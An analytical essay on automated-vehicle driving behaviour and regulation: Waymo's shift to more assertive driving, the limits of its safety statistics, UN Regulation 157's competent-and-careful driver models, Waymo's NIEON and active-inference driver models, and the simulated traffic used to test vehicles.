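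*El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (electrive, 2025) reports that passengers noticed Waymo's cars hesitating less, passing obstacles more closely and overtaking more quickly. It also mentions illegal U-turns and incomplete stops at stop signs. *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style Confirmed by Alphabet Unit* (EVMagz) reports that Waymo says its cars still follow traffic law but now apply "common sense". It also reports that police in San Bruno, California, stopped one of the driverless cars.

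The shorter hesitation and closer passing could mean that Waymo let its cars accept more risk before giving way, but they could equally come from a larger reward for progress or from new training data. An operator might want its cars to accept more risk because, in the merging model, a car that reacts to danger before the others usually ends up behind them. But if every operator does this, none gains an advantage and all the margins shrink.

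Rolling through a stop sign when nobody is near the junction may breach no safety margin, so a limit on risk will not prevent it. For the car to stop every time, the designer has to make stopping a separate rule.

### What the safety data can show

Waymo's overall record is good. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles without a human driver found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo (2026) has since extended its own analysis to 270 million miles, through June 2026, and estimates that at least 841 people avoided injury.

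These totals do not show whether assertive driving is safe, because they combine miles from before and after the change. If assertive driving had raised the rate of serious injuries by a third, the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen only from 85% to 80%, and would still look large. A better test would compare the same company's cars on the same streets before and after the change. It would also count near misses, since a pedestrian who jumps back from a car does not appear in injury statistics.

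Pixel Envy's blog post *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* objects that Waymo seems to treat its safety record as "a cushion for experimentation". The objection is fair if the company is giving up safety for speed. Ludwick argues that overly cautious driving also causes problems, and a car that stops unexpectedly can indeed get hit from behind. Waymo is in the best position to publish data from before and after the change, which could settle the question.

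### Who should choose

Passengers have a reasonable claim to choose how their ride feels, but one who selects a bold driving profile to save a few seconds exposes pedestrians and other drivers to some of the risk without their consent. A button for hurried driving would let passengers cut the safety margin whenever they were late. A company has a similar conflict of interest, because faster trips mean more fares, but it also knows far more than anyone else about its vehicles' sensors and brakes.

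According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. In its reading of RSS, a car must not drive aggressively but may drive assertively. That suggests dividing responsibility for the limits. A public authority would set the hard limit, including how hard a vehicle must assume the car ahead can brake. The company would have to prove the response time and braking it claims for its own vehicle. The passenger could move the soft limit, but only toward more caution.

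The headway a passenger can choose may also need an upper limit. A passenger who changes it from 2.6 s to 4 s arrives only 1.4 s later and has a more relaxing trip. If everyone did the same at 30 m/s, however, the lane would carry about 870 cars an hour instead of 1,290. An authority might therefore allow very long gaps on a quiet road and restrict them at rush hour, as long as the hard limit stayed the same.

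## Testing automated vehicles against a model of a competent driver

After a public authority sets limits for automated vehicles, it still has to judge whether a particular vehicle drives well enough. Serious crashes are so rare that comparing crash rates takes many millions of miles of driving, so manufacturers and regulators also test vehicles in simulation. In *Modelling Human Driver Behaviour in Highway Lane Change Interactions*, de Roodt (2025) explains that models of human drivers have two uses in these simulations. They can serve as the standard the vehicle has to meet, often called a reference driver, or control the simulated traffic around it. A reference driver should be sober and attentive, but realistic traffic must also include drivers who are impatient or looking at their phones.

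### The competent and careful driver

The best-known reference driver is in UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway without the driver's constant attention. A 2022 amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

An annex to the regulation, published by UNECE, the UN body responsible for vehicle rules, covers three dangerous situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes suddenly, or the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle. If a simulated "competent and careful" human driver would avoid the crash, the situation counts as preventable, and the automated vehicle must avoid the crash too. Otherwise the situation counts as unpreventable, although under the annex, automated vehicles are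 still expected to avoid some of these crashes.

The annex offers two models of this driver as guidance. The first can only brake, and it responds to a cut-in as follows.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| The other car counts as cutting in | Its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane |
| The cut-in counts as dangerous | Time to collision is below 2 s |
| Time to perceive the risk | 0.4 s |
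| Further delay before braking | 0.75 s |
| Braking | Builds up over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s², or 8.3 m/s² once the other car is fully in front |

This is a threshold model, since the driver ignores both ordinary wandering within a lane and cars that are far enough ahead.

Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, and a car in the next lane at 20 m/s starts moving across at 1 m/s. When the car passes the 0.375 m mark, it is 9.5 m ahead, so the time to collision is 1.9 s. The simulated driver takes 1.15 s to start braking, and by then the gap is 3.75 m. The gap shrinks to 1.2 m at full braking and 0.7 m when the two speeds match, so this crash is preventable. If the gap had been 8 m at that mark, the simulated driver would have hit the other car at a relative speed of about 12 km/h, and an automated vehicle that did the same would be excused. The crash is preventable only if the gap at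 the mark is more than about 8.8 m.

The 2 s limit is too short when the difference in speed is large. Suppose the other car has moved fully into the lane and is 20 m/s slower. Even a driver who has already noticed it, and needs only the 0.75 s delay, requires about 45 m to avoid it. Under a literal reading of the model, he can wait until the gap is 40 m.

### The fuzzy alternative

The second model has degrees of danger instead of a single limit, which is what "fuzzy" means here. It calculates two distances, much as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does, by assuming that the other car brakes at 7 m/s² and the driver responds after 0.75 s. The safe distance $d_{\text{safe}}$ is enough for him to stop by braking comfortably at 4 m/s², with 2 m to spare. The unsafe distance $d_{\text{unsafe}}$ is just enough if he brakes at his maximum of 6 m/s². For a gap $d$ in metres, the degree of danger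 is

$$\frac{d_{\text{safe}} - (d - 2)}{d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

but never less than 0 or more than 1. The driver multiplies this by 4 m/s² to get his braking. At the speeds in the example, he ignores a car more than about 72 m ahead, brakes at 2 m/s² for one 58 m ahead and brakes at 4 m/s² for anything closer than about 44 m. A second measure, which assumes that the other car holds its speed, raises the braking to as much as 6 m/s² when a collision is close.

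This driver also notices a cut-in earlier. He reacts if the other car, at its current sideways speed, would reach his side before he finished passing it, and he makes no allowance for wandering. In the example with the 8 m gap, he starts braking about 0.8 s before the first driver and avoids the other car by about 2 m, even if he never brakes harder than 4 m/s². The cut-in that was unpreventable under the first model is therefore preventable under this one.

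Reacting this early can cause needless braking. If the other car were 9.5 m ahead and merely drifting at 0.5 m/s within its own lane, the second driver could still brake at 4 m/s², which passengers would dislike. The test counts only collisions, so it doesn't penalize the reference driver for needless braking, and an automated vehicle may have to brake just as readily to match him.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman compared both models with real drivers in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*. They simulated how each model would have responded in 38 near-crashes involving cut-ins, taken from an American study that had filmed people's everyday driving. One model generally braked later than the people had and crashed in three of the events. This was more likely the first model, given the 2 s limit.

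A competent and careful driver should probably not crash in situations where ordinary drivers avoided a collision. However, the comparison is slightly biased against the models because the researchers selected only events in which people did not collide. The sample leaves out other drivers who crashed in equally difficult situations.

### A new regulation without a fixed driver

Regulation No. 157 covers only lane keeping systems. In June 2026 a UN forum approved rules for automated driving in general, which require a vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules for countries that approve vehicles under a shared UN agreement will become Regulation No. 185. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives those countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless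 more than a fifth of them do.

The draft guidance largely lets manufacturers define what a competent driver would do. One proposed wording, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and does not presume that any one approach is best. A British proposal in the same document mentions both reference drivers and standards based on behaviour. This freedom is useful because a pair of braking formulas cannot cover a city junction, but it also means a manufacturer could choose the reference driver that its vehicle can most easily outperform. An authority could guard against this by asking for the driver model's results on a set of real crashes and near-crashes that the manufacturer did not choose.

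The old regulation will continue alongside the new one. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal, sent for a vote in June 2026, to exempt lane keeping systems already approved under the new rules.

### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo developed its own reference driver, NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. This driver is never drunk or tired and is always looking at the danger when it develops, so NIEON is a higher standard than the average driver, who sometimes looks away.

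NIEON differs from the driver models in Regulation No. 157 mainly in its response time. The regulation's first model always starts braking 1.15 s after the risk appears. Real response times depend on the situation, and people generally respond sooner when a conflict develops faster. It is also hard to say when the risk appears. If a car at a side road creeps forward, the risk could begin with its first movement or only when it crosses the line.

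Waymo times a driver's response from the moment the driver should be surprised. Drivers expect other people to stay in their lanes and give way when they should, so timing starts when what they see no longer fits that expectation. Drivers act once enough surprising evidence has built up.

A simplified calculation shows why this produces different response times. Suppose surprise starts at zero and grows steadily at a rate $k$, and the driver responds when the accumulated total reaches 1. The total after $t$ seconds is $kt^2/2$, so the response time is

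$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}.$$

If $k$ is 0.5, the driver responds after 2 s. She responds after 1 s if the conflict develops four times as fast, so no fixed reaction time would fit both cases.

In 2022 Waymo compared NIEON with its own driving system in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, with each taking the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. Waymo reported that NIEON would have avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's system 75%. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest because it covered few crashes and software that Waymo has since changed, and because the company can now compare real injury rates over hundreds of millions of miles. The method is still useful for a new vehicle or a major software update, which has no such record yet.

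### A driver who acts on surprise

NIEON's timing model predicts when a driver responds. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), Schumann, Engström and colleagues from Waymo and Delft University of Technology extended the idea to what the driver does next.

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which living things act so as to observe what they expect and prefer to observe. The simulated driver prefers to travel at her desired speed, stay in her lane, use the pedals and the wheel gently, avoid collisions, and keep enough distance to stop if the other car brakes suddenly. Each preference is a probability distribution, so she treats observations she dislikes as improbable.

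Every 0.2 s she predicts many possible movements of the other car over the next six seconds. At first she gives more weight to those that obey the rules of the road, but she relaxes this assumption once the other driver breaks them. She then calculates her surprise, $\epsilon_t$, which is how far her current plan falls short of the best outcome she could wish for, and adds it to a running total:

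$$E_t = E_{t-1} + \lambda\,\epsilon_t.$$

$\lambda$ sets how quickly evidence builds up. While $E_t$ is below 1, the driver keeps her plan and only adds a step to the end of it. When $E_t$ reaches 1, she makes a new plan.

In one simulation, the simulated driver was following another car at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 s when the car ahead braked hard. The driver took 0.6 s to perceive the braking, because the model includes the limits of human sight, and another 0.6 s to accumulate enough surprise to respond. Moving a foot between the pedals took 0.2 s, for a total response time of 1.4 s.

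Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of conflict.

| Conflict | Human data | How the model compared |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | Earlier studies of response times and braking | Responded later when the gap was longer and braked harder when the conflict was more urgent, as people do |
| Oncoming car crosses into the lane | 21 or 22 simulator drivers in each of three versions | Swerved the same way as most people in two versions and usually crashed in the third, as they did |
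| Car turns into the road without giving way | 26 simulator drivers in each of two versions | Typical response times mostly within 0.2 s of people's |

The last result is the most persuasive because the researchers had tuned 13 parameters by hand to match the first two conflicts and left them unchanged for the third. The model did less well on individual differences, as its response times varied less than people's. It also steered at least half a second too late when the oncoming car came only partly into the lane.

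In the hardest version of the oncoming conflict, where the other car headed straight for the simulated driver, the model crashed in 82% of simulations. That fell to 52% when the researchers increased the number of plans the model evaluated tenfold. Removing the build-up of surprise, so that the driver replanned at every step, prevented all the crashes in the harder of the two junction conflicts. But the change caused crashes when the oncoming car came only partly into the lane, because the driver braked to a standstill and could no longer steer out of the way.

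The more faithfully the model reproduces human failures, the more crashes count as acceptable when it is used as a standard. An automated vehicle does not need time to move a foot between pedals, and it can evaluate far more plans than a person. The human model is useful for finding the minimum that a vehicle must achieve, but a version without the human limits would better show what it should achieve.

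### Satisficing about when to think

The driver in this model satisfices in one respect, because she can keep a mediocre plan until enough evidence has built up against it, rather than looking for a better one at every moment. In the merging model of Siebinga and colleagues, a driver also keeps a plan until the risk crosses a threshold, but that threshold applies to the present risk, not to an accumulated total.

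In other respects the model optimises. When it replans, it looks for the plan with the lowest expected free energy, a score that combines how well the outcome should match its preferences with how much it would learn. The learning term made almost no difference in these conflicts. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that without this term, the model resembles ordinary model predictive control with uncertain beliefs. Even when the model keeps its current plan, it extends it with the best available step. Because it considers only a limited number of plans, it may not find the best one.

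The modeled driver also has no range of outcomes to which she is indifferent, because even a small dissatisfaction keeps adding up. With the published parameter values, being stuck 5 m/s below her desired speed would by itself bring her to the threshold in about two minutes, and being stuck 1 m/s below it would do so in about 50 minutes. Schumann and colleagues suggest that a later version could let surprise fade over time. The surprise from a small enough dissatisfaction would then fade as fast as it accumulated and never prompt a new plan, which would make her much more like the driver in Summala's comfort zone model.

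### Driver models as simulated traffic

The simplest way to put traffic around a simulated vehicle is to replay recorded traffic, but the replayed cars cannot react to it. If the vehicle under test slows down earlier than the car it replaced in the recording, the car behind may hit it. Cars that follow simple rules such as the Intelligent Driver Model do react, but Rahmani and colleagues point out that these rules reproduce the overall flow of traffic better than the differences between individual drivers.

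Recordings also contain few dangerous events. Sarkar and Czarnecki addressed this in 2019 with a traffic model based on bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited information and effort. They used it to estimate how probable rare events are and to generate new ones. A tester with such a model can make rare behaviour common in the simulation and correct for it afterwards. Suppose a reckless cut-in happens once in 100,000 encounters. If the tester makes it happen once in ten, each one should count as 1/10,000 of an event when she estimates the crash rate. She gets thousands of examples from a test that would otherwise have produced one or none. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the one in 100,000 figure, which is hard to check because the event is rare.

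Most benchmarks test planners against only one kind of reactive simulated driver, the Intelligent Driver Model. Distelzweig and colleagues used several kinds of traffic in their 1,000 difficult scenes. The table gives scores out of 100 for the rule-based planner, the self-play policy and a combination that uses the self-play policy only when the rule-based planner finds no acceptable option.

| Traffic | Rule-based | Self-play | Combination |
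|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 24 | 45 | 57 |
| Copies of the self-play policy | 29 | 59 | 74 |
| Aggressive drivers | 21 | 46 | 53 |
| Normal drivers | 14 | 43 | 47 |
| Cautious drivers | 8 | 40 | 39 |

Every planner scored worst among the cautious drivers. These drivers block the road when they wait for each other, and the rule-based planner cannot change lanes to get past them. A company that tested only with the Intelligent Driver Model would find the combination best by a wide margin, but among cautious drivers it has no advantage over self-play. However, the cautious drivers may be unrealistically slow, which could partly explain the low scores. On average, they ended up much further from where the recorded drivers had gone than the aggressive drivers did.

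### Mechanistic and learnt drivers

In a mechanistic model, such as that of Schumann and colleagues, each part represents something a driver does, such as perceiving or moving a foot. A learnt model is a neural network trained to reproduce recorded driving. Learnt models are more realistic in ordinary traffic. In tests by Distelzweig and colleagues, the learnt model SMART scored 0.74 for realism in the difficult scenes, compared with 0.67 for the Intelligent Driver Model and 0.80 for the recordings.

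Learnt models are less suited to conflicts, because their training data contain so few of them. Schumann and colleagues tested one such model, ADAPT, on the oncoming-car conflict and found that it did not capture human behaviour well. With a mechanistic model, a tester can also see why a simulated driver crashed and change one cause at a time, for example by making the driver slower to notice danger.

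Newer learnt models trained on more near-crashes may do better, and one poor result does not show that learnt models in general will fail. Mechanistic models also have practical problems. The active inference model is slow to run because it searches through so many plans. Its rules of the road are written separately for each conflict, and the other car in it never reacts. For now, it would be sensible to use learnt models for routine traffic and mechanistic ones for the few seconds around a conflict.

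### Who created the conflict

All these reference drivers take over after the conflict has begun, from the position the automated vehicle is already in. The test therefore measures how well the vehicle escapes danger, but not whether its earlier driving led to that danger.

The closer an automated vehicle follows the car ahead, the more crashes count as unpreventable under the first driver model in Regulation No. 157. Suppose two automated vehicles are following other cars at 30 m/s, one with a headway of 2 s and the other with 1.2 s, and both cars ahead brake at 1 g, about as hard as a car can. The model needs a headway of about 1.9 s to avoid a crash here. A crash is therefore preventable for the vehicle at 2 s but unpreventable for the one at 1.2 s, because the competent driver would also have crashed from the same starting position.

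The annex partly avoids this by assuming a headway of 2 s in its own examples of sudden braking. That works for following another vehicle because headway is a single number. It is harder to specify in advance how a vehicle should approach a merge or when it should change lanes, and a policy trained to maximise progress is most likely to push in front of other vehicles during these manoeuvres.

A better test would start the reference driver 10 or 20 seconds earlier and let it choose its own speed and gaps. If the reference driver never gets into the conflict, the automated vehicle should have avoided it too. Besides emergency reactions, this reference driver needs a motive to make progress and a limit on what it will do to make progress, both of which threshold models already include.

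### Reference drivers for lane changes

Researchers have begun to build reference drivers for lane changes. As de Roodt recounts, Donà and colleagues (2023) modelled how a driver swerves into another lane to avoid a collision, a situation that still begins with a conflict. A 2024 model by Wang, Guo and colleagues simulates a driver's decisions when merging onto a motorway, but it represents interaction mainly as the driver reacting to traffic that does not react to her.

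De Roodt extended the merging model of Siebinga and colleagues to optional lane changes, in which a driver overtakes because the car ahead is slow. Each driver in the model keeps a plan until the risk of collision passes a personal threshold of between 0.4 and 0.5. The driver also considers overtaking if the car ahead has been too slow for long enough, with "too slow" defined as a speed difference of more than 3 or 4 m/s. The driver therefore tolerates a slightly slow car, as someone with a modest aspiration level would.

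De Roodt compared the model with drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. The simulated drivers moved into gaps broadly similar to those people chose. Some also started to change lanes and then gave up, which earlier models of lane-changing decisions do not allow for. None of the simulated drivers crashed, but the recordings contained mostly ordinary driving, so the model's behaviour in near-crashes is unknown.

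The recordings also suggest a way to measure aggression. After a lane change began, the driver changing lanes usually sped up and the driver behind usually slowed down, so both helped to keep the gap open. A tester could measure how much of this speed adjustment an automated vehicle leaves to other drivers. If a reference driver makes the car behind slow by 1 m/s and the automated vehicle makes it slow by 4 m/s in the same traffic, the automated vehicle is pushing in, even if nobody comes close to crashing.

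De Roodt's model is not ready for this kind of testing. Its simulated following drivers detect a lane change only once it is clearly under way, and they slow down less than real drivers do, so a vehicle that pushed in would seem to impose less on them than it would on real drivers. The model also predicts the other car's path by extending its current movement, and it ignores indicators.

Even with better models of following drivers, someone would have to decide which drivers the reference model should resemble. The recordings include people who cut in sharply, and fitting a model to all the drivers would include some of that behavior in its standard of normal driving. Regulation No. 157 calls for a driver who is careful as well as competent, and we cannot tell which drivers were being careful from the recorded gaps between vehicles alone.
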